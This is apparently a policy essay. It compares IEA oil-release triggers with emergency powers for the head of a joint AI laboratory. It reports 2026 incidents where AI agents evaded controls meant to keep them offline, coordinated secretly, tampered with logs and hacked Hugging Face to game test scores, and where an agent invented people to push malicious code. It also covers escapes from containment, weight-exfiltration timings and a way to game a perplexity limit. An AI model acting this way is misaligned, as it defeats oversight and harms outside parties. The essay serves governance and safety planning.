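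Economists have compared rules with discretion more carefully for food than for oil. *Rules versus Discretion in Food Storage Policies* (Gouel, 2013) modelled a developing country whose consumers cannot insure themselves against high prices. The best simple price rule achieved three quarters of the gains of the best discretionary policy, and a constant subsidy for private storage did about as well as discretion. But the model assumes that a government with discretion always makes the best possible choice. The IEA's board took four months to decide on Libya, so a decent rule might compare better with real governments than the model suggests.

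### What a fixed rule would miss

A threshold measures only what the people who set it expected to matter. After Katrina, a rule that counted only crude oil would have released crude when the main shortage was of petrol. In 2011, only some members released oil, and an Ifri commentary welcomed this willingness to tailor the response to the event. A rule could cover several products and regions, but each addition would make it harder to agree on and to measure.

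The data also arrive late. Even the people who decide on American releases tend to use "back-of-the-envelope estimates", according to Resources for the Future's *Smarter SPR Decisions*. A board can act on a rough estimate, but an automatic rule needs a number that governments will accept when it goes against their interests.

Exporters can exploit a rule they know, and thresholds for AI systems have the same problem. If members replace any loss above 1.5 mb/d, a hostile exporter can cut 1.4 mb/d without triggering a release. If members sell 2 mb/d whenever oil costs more than $100 a barrel, producers can cut output by the same amount and keep the price where it was. Members with 1,200 million barrels would run out after 600 days. Exporters find it harder to plan around a decision that members haven't made yet, but discretion doesn't remove the risk. The Dallas Fed's *A Ban on U.S. Crude Oil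 Exports Would Not Lower Gasoline Prices* noted that when Biden announced a release in November 2021, his administration could only hope that OPEC and its allies would not cut production in response.

### Should the trigger be volume or price?

A volume trigger responds to lost supply, which is what the IEA says its stocks are for. It does not respond to panic buying, so the treaty's threshold was not reached in 1979 while oil prices doubled. A price trigger would have activated in that crisis. It would also have activated before the board acted in 2026, since the price had risen by about half by 6 March, five days before the decision. Prices are public and available every minute, and using them does not require an estimate of Saudi Arabia's spare capacity.

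But prices also rise when the world economy booms, which is one reason the IEA rejects them as a trigger. CFR, an American think tank, warned that using the reserve as a "Federal Reserve of Oil" would tempt politicians to protect voters from expensive fuel.

Futures prices, which traders agree on today for oil to be delivered later, could help distinguish a boom in demand from a disruption in supply. If traders expect a shortage to pass, oil for immediate delivery becomes much more expensive than oil for delivery in a year, while a lasting rise in demand should push up both prices. Newell and Prest, whose study the Resources for the Future article describes, examined how officials could use this information. A rule could go further and start a release when the gap between the two prices exceeds a set amount. The rule would still react to fear of a shortage as well as to lost oil, but releases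 are partly meant to calm that fear.

The classic automatic rule is a price band. *Optimal Commodity Stock-Piling Rules* describes an agency that sells from its stocks when the price rises above an upper limit and buys when it falls below a lower one, much as governments peg exchange rates. Like a peg, the band fails once the agency has nothing left to sell.

Governments can also bind themselves through contracts. *Drawing down the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* proposes that the US government sell futures contracts for reserve oil during a disruption. The guarantee of later supply lowers the expected future price, so companies hoard less and today's price falls too. In simulations, these sales substantially reduced the harm from a disruption and let the government postpone or sometimes avoid taking oil out of the reserve. An official would still have to decide when to sell the contracts.

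Employ America's *The option to write options* proposes a more automatic method for refilling the reserve. The government would sell put options, which give producers the right to sell it oil at a fixed price, and producers would use them if the market price fell below that level. The same idea could work for releases. If the government sold companies options to buy 100 million barrels at $120 a barrel, they would claim the oil when the price rose above $120, without a new decision by officials. Unlike a price band, this method would limit the loss of stocks to the number of barrels the options covered.

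### A release that starts too early, and one that starts too late

Suppose members hold 1,200 million barrels and must sell 2 mb/d whenever oil costs more than $100 a barrel. A boom in Asia keeps the price above that level for a year, even with the extra oil. Members sell 730 million barrels and have 470 million left. Then a war closes a major strait, and members release 4 mb/d. The remaining stocks last less than four months, whereas the full stockpile would have lasted ten.

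Governments can make this mistake without a rule. The American reserve was at 58 per cent of its capacity when the 2026 crisis began, and the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, blames Biden's releases for the low level. But the low level does not appear to have limited the first American release. According to Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, the government planned to deliver its oil over 120 days at about 1.4 mb/d, while the reserve's official maximum rate was 4.4 mb/d.

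An automatic trigger could start a release too late. Suppose a rule requires a loss of at least 1.5 mb/d for seven days. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, members feared that the market would lose Russian oil, but it had lost very little by then. If exports had then fallen steadily by 0.25 mb/d each week, the loss would have reached 1.5 mb/d on 7 April and the release would have started on 14 April. The board actually decided on a release on 1 March, 44 days earlier. By mid-April the world would have lost about 40 million barrels, and companies would have had seven weeks to hoard oil. On 21 March, EPRINC's *Seeking Gasoline Price Relief Through Strategic Petroleum Reserve Sales (Revised)* (2022) still argued that no war, embargo or accident was impairing oil supplies.

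The same volume rule would have had mixed results in the other crises.

| Crisis | When the rule would have started a release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 13 August 1990 | Notice on 17 January 1991 |
| Katrina | 5 September 2005 | Notice on 2 September |
| Libya | Probably never, since the loss peaked at about 1.4 mb/d | Decision on 23 June 2011 |
| Hormuz | Between 7 and 13 March 2026, depending on when the loss reached 1.5 mb/d | Decision on 11 March |

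A threshold of 1.25 mb/d would have triggered a release during the Libyan disruption in the spring of 2011, but it is easy to choose a good threshold in hindsight. An automatic trigger would have helped most clearly in 1990, when the price of oil doubled while the board waited.

### How much depends on the rule?

The decision rule probably explains only a small part of the difference between good and bad outcomes. At best, a better trigger brings forward the whole effect of a release, which Kilian and Zhou estimate at 6 to 11 per cent of the price. In their model, unexplained changes in the American reserve account for 8 per cent of the variation in oil prices over four decades. The length of a disruption matters more. The Dallas Fed modelled a closure of the Strait of Hormuz and put the peak price of American oil at $98 a barrel if the closure lasted one quarter, $115 if it lasted two and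 $132 if it lasted three. Each extra quarter adds $17, which is more than the estimated effect of any of the three American releases.

The trigger was not the main weakness in 2026 either. Deciding five days earlier, on 6 March, would have put 22 million barrels on the market sooner if members had delivered 4.4 mb/d, the rate needed to finish within 90 days. Delivering at that rate instead of 1.6 mb/d would have added about 250 million barrels in the first 90 days, more than ten times as much. A rule that fixed the delivery schedule but let the board choose the starting date might therefore have helped more than an automatic start.

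Even a small percentage cut in the oil bill saves a lot of money. If members consume 45 mb/d, a price cut of $5 for 90 days saves their consumers about $20 billion, although oil producers in the same countries lose part of that. A false alarm could cost fairly little by comparison. A default release of 1 mb/d for 30 days would use 30 million barrels, less than 3 per cent of the public stocks left in October 2026, and the board could stop or enlarge the release once it knew more.

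An automatic trigger would have been most useful in 1990 and 2011, when governments were slow to agree that they should act. But some of them would also have been most tempted to ignore it then, because each government would still have had to release its own oil.

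## What emergencies could the head of a joint AI laboratory face?

The head of a joint AI laboratory would have minutes to respond to some emergencies and weeks for others. In the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed in the summer of 2026, finding out what was wrong took much longer than stopping it. The main plans for a joint laboratory cover ownership and voting in some detail, but leave open who could stop a dangerous system at short notice.

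### Plans for a joint laboratory

Many of these plans are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count by the Simon Institute of 14 proposals and three existing projects with that label. Some would only test AI models, while others would build the most advanced ones.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) set out an early plan for a joint AI laboratory. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Stopping work in an emergency would be easier because no competitor could overtake the laboratory in the meantime.

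The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, proposes a European institution with partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. A board of national political representatives, advised by two expert boards, would set strategy, while the leadership would have full autonomy over daily work. The institution would have a "Responsible Governance Plan", with triggers agreed in advance for adding checks as AI becomes more capable. These triggers would change how the institution is governed, but they would not settle who may stop a system in an emergency. Stopping a large training run could count as daily work or as strategy.

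*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to compete alone. It calls for quick decisions and "operational autonomy for appointed leadership", overseen by member states, so that slow consensus does not make the project fall behind. It does not discuss emergencies.

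Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed voting rules. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The paper models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat was a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

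The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision.

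Stopping a training run and withdrawing a deployed model are not on the list of major decisions. The United States could apparently order or prevent either one by itself. But the data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could access. If each leader could use them alone, any one of the nine governments could shut the data centres down. The plan does not explain who could turn them back on. It has a board of governors but no director, and companies would develop the AI under contract.

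A European project may become the first such laboratory. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans for a non-profit laboratory whose early research would include AI that acts on its own.

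### How much time there would be

The times below are estimates, based where possible on what happened in 2026.

| Emergency | Time to act | Immediate decisions | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model, or an intrusion in progress | Minutes to hours | Isolate systems, cancel passwords | Warn governments, resume work |
| A system acting outside its permitted limits | Minutes to hours once someone notices | Isolate the system, stop its runs | Warn those affected, pause related training, resume work |
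| Dangerous misuse after release | Hours to days | Restrict or withdraw the model, warn governments | Restore access |
| A dangerous capability found during training | Days to weeks, if the model is contained | Restrict access, pause training | Warn governments, resume or abandon the run |
| Pressure or seizure by a host state | Hours to months | Warn the other members, secure the weights | Comply, negotiate, or stop and later resume work |

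A thief who has reached a model's weights only needs to copy them. If the files take up 2 terabytes, this takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. A laboratory that limits outgoing traffic to the slower speed beforehand therefore has almost two days to notice the theft instead of less than half an hour. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

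An intruder can also spread quickly. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

### When the intruder is the laboratory's own AI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on cybersecurity problems. Some of the problems may have had no solution, and the models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline, exchanged messages and broke into other companies' systems to try to get better scores. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that outside investigators found that 1,200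 agents had used an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It repairs the affected service and later resumes the tests.
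- **8 July:** Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.
- **11-13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its role, a day after discovering it.

The alert that ended the tests came 68 days after the first message, but OpenAI began stopping the tests that same day. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of these exchanges in May. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

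Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed a similar problem sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised actions on the internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert.

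The head of a laboratory may not hear of an emergency until three months after it began. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models only when it searched more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest intrusion dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July.

### Misuse, dangerous capabilities and the host state

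If people misuse a model after its release, the time available to respond depends on the type of misuse. A cyberattack can cause harm within hours, while building a biological weapon would probably take much longer. A laboratory that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access the same day, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

A dangerous capability found during training should leave more time to respond. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Since the public could not use the model yet, the company had time to decide what to do with it. But an unreleased model can also do harm. In OpenAI's incident, the model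 that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only.

Pressure from a host state is the hardest case for a joint laboratory, because the host is probably also one of its owners. A US order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how quickly a host can act. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening. It had released Fable widely that week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

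The same order to a joint laboratory in the United States could cut off British or Japanese staff, and perhaps their governments, from a model their countries had helped pay for. The head would have to obey the host country's law or break it, whatever the other members wanted.

To guard against a takeover, Forethought's plan would place half the computing power outside the United States and divide the encrypted weights among the founders. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, if this is technically possible. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so the encryption would protect stored copies better than one in use.

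### Which decisions can be undone?

| Decision | How to reverse it | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a system | Reconnect it | Unfinished work, and services that depended on it |
| Stop training | Restart from the last saved copy | Time, money and a lead over competitors |
| Withdraw a model the laboratory runs itself | Restore access | Users' work and trust |
| Warn governments | Correct the warning | Secrecy, and control over how they respond |
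| Resume work | Stop again | Whatever a dangerous system did in the meantime |

Stopping can still be expensive. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its laboratory would need about €25 billion for data centres in the first three years. If the laboratory spent all of that on chips that last four years, each idle week would waste about €120 million. A pause that lets competitors overtake the laboratory might do much more harm. But stopping a training run for a day because of a false alarm does limited damage, whereas failing to stop a theft for a day could mean losing the model permanently.

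A laboratory should be more cautious about resuming work than OpenAI was in early July. OpenAI's security team had repaired the faults it knew about but did not yet understand that agents with separate tasks were working together. The agents rebuilt their message board on the day OpenAI finished repairing the service.

A warning can also be hard to take back. If the head tells member governments that a model may have escaped, one of them might cut its network links or seize a data centre before the laboratory has checked whether it did. But waiting for certainty is risky too. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its own agents were responsible.

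### Who can stop a system or withdraw a model now?

AI companies are shifting the power to stop a single run towards staff on duty and automatic tools. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It says that people carry out this pause and that fully automatic shutdown is a later goal, although Nolan describes the pause as automatic. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Anthropic has a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

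The companies' leaders decide on longer pauses. After the July incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of it then resumed, but some training environments had to wait for a manual review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

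In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced a different kind of delay that November. He wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic could decide this without asking a government or a competitor, and it could presumably also have decided not to wait.

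Company safety frameworks limit this freedom somewhat. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and the Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed laboratory to build on them. Under its proposal, a model that passed a set level of skill in, for example, synthetic biology would need closer monitoring and better protection against theft. The companies wrote their own frameworks, and the centre noted in early 2025 that the most advanced ones were still voluntary.

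Competition makes such powers harder to use. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. They argued that no company could reasonably slow down alone, as Axios reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A joint laboratory with serious competitors would face the same pressure, and its head might hesitate to use even a clear power to stop.

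Governments can restrict a company's AI models without the company's consent. The June export control order on Anthropic's models cut off users around the world, but it took only one minister's signature and no vote by allied governments. The US government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported. The minister's authority was closer to a unilateral emergency power than anything the IEA's Executive Director has had.

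### Plans for AI emergencies

Proposals for international agreements have concentrated on slowing AI development over months or years, which would not help much with an intrusion that lasts 13 hours. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It gave few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. A summary from Fudan University describes a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with domestic regulation, which would not help much with such an intrusion either.

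Forethought's draft treaty would commit its laboratory to a "responsible scaling policy", which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. Such a policy could include emergency rules, but the draft has no emergency procedure of its own.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closer to a plan for the first hours. It deals with catastrophic cases in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher divides them into two types:

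- In accidental cases, control fails because of how systems interact, for example when many agents begin to coordinate faster than people can follow. These call for "circuit breakers", automatic stops that people prepare in advance and can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange.
- In adversarial cases, an AI system deliberately works against human control. These call for escalating steps that someone with authority approves one at a time, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks or even power supplies.

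This makes sense if people can tell the cases apart, but OpenAI's incident was hard to classify even though it was far less severe. The agents began coordinating without instructions, which fits the accidental type. They also evaded controls and tampered with records of their actions, which looks adversarial, although apparently they only wanted better test scores and had no longer-term plan. Investigators needed weeks to establish this. A laboratory could reasonably stop its own machines automatically and work out the motive later. Shutting down a public network on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

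Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because the problem may return. OpenAI's restart in July was a small example of this. The framework leaves out detection and verification, which took most of the time in 2026.

Governments would have to be ready as well. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that governments were unprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. It suggests that companies share detailed accident scenarios with governments, which could use them in response plans and exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) draws on the country's general emergency law, which covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. That law assigns responsibilities within one state, but the members of a joint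 laboratory would need to agree on them across borders, including which government to call first and who may order a restart.

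## Could agreed triggers and a fast board replace the head's emergency powers?

Agreed triggers and a fast board could handle most emergencies that a joint laboratory can expect. They would fail in an emergency that the members had not planned for and that moved faster than the board could vote. A head with unilateral power could act then, though not necessarily well.

### The argument for replacement

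The argument has four premises:

1. The members can foresee the kinds of emergency the laboratory will face.
2. A measurable sign of the emergency will appear in time.
3. The members can agree on the right response in advance.
4. The board can act before the emergency causes serious harm.

Not all of these conditions have to hold in every emergency. If the members have foreseen an emergency, can measure it and have agreed on a response, they can use default activation or a delegated plan even if the board needs a week to meet. A board that can meet and decide in time can also respond to an emergency that nobody foresaw. The head needs unilateral power only when both routes fail.

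The IEA has managed for half a century without giving its head emergency powers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a laboratory could do the same. Even if the Executive Director had ordered a release in March 2011, reluctant governments would still have had to open their stocks. The head of a laboratory could use such a power immediately.

### Can the members foresee the emergencies?

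The IEA's planners were usually right about the type of emergency and wrong about the details. They expected producers to cut exports, but in 1979 panic buying caused much of the damage. After Katrina and in 2026, refined fuel was scarce, but most of the released stocks were crude.

AI companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, but it paused some training in the summer of 2026, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI improved its security after the attack on Hugging Face, but another model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The upgrades had proved insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI knew by then that a model might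 escape, but it had not identified every way that could happen.

Supporters of replacing the head's powers can answer that the members need not know how an emergency will start, because isolating a cluster of computers stops a thief, a disobedient agent or a faulty program. A laboratory is better placed here than the IEA, whose crude oil is of little use when refineries are shut. This answer is convincing for anything that happens on the laboratory's own machines, but it does not help once someone has a copy of the model elsewhere, or if the host government is ordering the laboratory to keep a system running.

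### Will a measurable sign appear in time?

The Secretariat can express a supply loss in barrels, even if it has to estimate some of them. A laboratory has more precise data about its own computers, such as network traffic and the commands agents run. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the September escape, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In the summer, more than two months passed between the agents' first message and the alert that ended the tests.

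But people can overlook a warning sign in their records. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the company found another intrusion that its first search had missed. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with health insurance statistics, and the Australian authorities did not hear of it until September.

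Signs of a dangerous capability are harder to read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. If a board had agreed to pause training once AI doubled the pace of research, honest experts with full access might have disagreed about whether that had happened.

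Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to count, but it is the least direct measure of danger.

The head would have to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, and more power would not improve the interpretation. But a person can act on something that no rule covers, such as a warning from an engineer who has noticed odd behaviour and cannot yet explain it.

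### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a possible trigger with a precise definition, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the probability a model gives the correct next word has a geometric average of one in five, its perplexity is 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed perplexity as a common measure for safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached "a certain concrete milestone". On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how far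 AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

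The measure covers only pretraining, so it misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

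Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some words in the test a probability of zero.

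A company could also cheat less obviously. Suppose a model's perplexity must be at least 5, and a new model's is 4.8. If one word in 200 contains a Z, the company only has to make the model assign those words about 1/3,500 of their usual probability. The natural logarithm of 3,500 is about 8.2, so averaged over 200 words the change adds 0.041 to the loss, which raises the perplexity to 5. The model would then meet the limit while remaining as capable as before.

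The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that do not behave as intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Some of these problems were foreseeable. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their AI laws on pretraining growth just as companies were turning to other methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have registered hardly any of the progress between them. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would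 restrict more now.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They expect people would notice blatant cheating and developers could improve the standard over time. But they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's post does not name one. A joint laboratory would have the advantage that it could use the same test for all its models instead of comparing figures from different companies. Its own staff would still choose the training methods that determine the number, so an auditor who answers to the board should do the measuring.

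Perplexity resembles the treaty's 7 per cent threshold, which measured missing oil but not panic buying. It is also too slow for many emergencies. A perplexity limit could remove the head's discretion over whether to train a stronger model, but it would not have revealed the September escape.

### Can the members agree on a response in advance?

The first steps are the easiest to agree on. Staff could isolate the affected machines, cancel passwords and keep a record of what happened. In the 1980s IEA governments refused to fix stock releases in advance because the right size depended on the disruption, but isolating a cluster doesn't require a similar decision about size.

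*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes a similar case for preparing early. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI development at some point, and thinks they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one. A board that first meets during an emergency will likewise adopt a flawed response if nobody has prepared a better one.

The agreed response also has to work. In September a person at OpenAI acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The IEA's exercises have a related weakness because no oil moves in them. A laboratory could do better by actually disconnecting a cluster for an hour every few months.

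Agreeing in advance on when to resume is much harder. OpenAI said it would restart work after confirming its fixes and doing more adversarial tests, and that the model involved would not resume training. A board could adopt such conditions beforehand, but someone would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough. Larsen and colleagues warn that during a long pause researchers may keep finding better methods, so that capabilities jump when the limit ends, or that someone may steal those methods. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. Someone would have to weigh these risks during the pause, but usually would not have to decide within an hour.

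### Can the board act before serious harm?

Time is the biggest difference between the two cases, though not the only one.

| | Oil release | Joint AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An estimated loss in barrels | Alerts and test results that may have harmless explanations |
| Time before serious harm | Often weeks, thanks to stocks and oil at sea | Sometimes minutes |
| Time before a response works | Days to weeks | Seconds to minutes on its own machines |
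| Who carries it out | Each government, with its own oil | The laboratory's staff |
| If one government refuses | The others can still sell | If it is the host, perhaps nobody can act |
| Who sees the evidence | Many of the figures are public | Perhaps a few people with clearance |

A 24-hour consultation is fast for oil but would have been too slow to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The IEA can take a day because commercial stocks keep refineries running in the meantime, but a laboratory has no such buffer.

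An oil release needs an early decision because the oil takes weeks to arrive, but a laboratory can stop its machines first and let the board consider the matter the next day. This is probably the best argument for replacing the head's emergency powers, since only the stop has to be fast.

Secrecy makes the board's part harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that competitors wouldn't see it, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave rivals a clearer picture of the company. If nine governments each wanted to see proof before voting, it could leak from nine more places. They could instead rely on inspectors they trust, much as IEA governments rely on the Secretariat's estimates.

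The host government is a more serious problem. Emergency oil is spread across the member countries, so no government controls all of it, but a laboratory on one site depends on one country's police, courts and electricity. If the host wants a system to keep running, the other members cannot stop it by voting. Neither can a head with unilateral power, who is subject to the same police. A second site in another country would help more than any change in the voting rules.

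### One incident under four designs

Suppose a laboratory with nine member states has a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. At 02:00 on a Sunday, data start leaving the training cluster for an unknown server at 1 gigabit a second. If the data are the weights, the copy will be complete at 06:27. The monitoring system raises an alert at 02:15 and an engineer acknowledges it at 02:18, as quickly as at OpenAI in September. The cause could be a thief, the model itself or a badly configured backup.

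At 03:00 staff trace the server to a cloud company, which could block it. Nobody thought of this when the members wrote the emergency plan. Calling the company would also reveal to outsiders that the model may have leaked.

- **Default activation:** Under a standing rule, the cluster disconnects 30 minutes after the alert unless staff show that it is false. It disconnects at 02:45.
- **Fresh board vote:** The head calls the board at 02:30, and it votes at 05:30. This is very fast, since even the quickest estimate for the IEA's consultation in 2005 is ten hours. Staff disconnect the cluster at 05:35.
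- **Delegated activation:** The plan lets the head isolate a cluster if there is reason to suspect theft. The engineer reaches the head at 02:25, and the head gives the order at 02:35.
- **Unilateral emergency power:** The head takes the same ten minutes and gives the same order at 02:35, but can also call the cloud company at 03:00 without asking anyone.

In the designs where the head cannot act alone, the board has to approve the call to the cloud company, and it needs three hours to meet and vote.

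| | Default activation | Fresh board vote | Delegated activation | Unilateral power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cluster disconnected | 02:45 | 05:35 | 02:35 | 02:35 |
| Share of the weights copied | 17% | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Cloud company called | 06:00 | 05:30 | 06:00 | 03:00 |

Delegated activation disconnects the cluster three hours sooner than a fresh vote. Unilateral power disconnects it no faster than delegated activation, but saves three hours on the step nobody had foreseen. Those hours could matter a great deal if the thief has a complete copy of the model, but may not if the thief has only an eighth of it.

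The result depends on whether the head can be reached and whether the automatic stop works. If the head is on a plane until morning and has no deputy, neither delegated nor unilateral power can be used, but the standing rule still works. If the automatic stop fails and an engineer needs two and a half hours to stop the transfer by hand, as happened in September, 63 per cent of the weights have been transferred by 04:48.

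At 10 gigabits a second, the thief has everything by 02:27, before any of the four designs has acted. Only a limit on outgoing traffic or an immediate automatic block would help. For the fastest emergencies, preventive controls like these matter more than who has the power to decide, but the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Nolan in September that serious ones "still seem to be missing".

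### False alarms and missed emergencies

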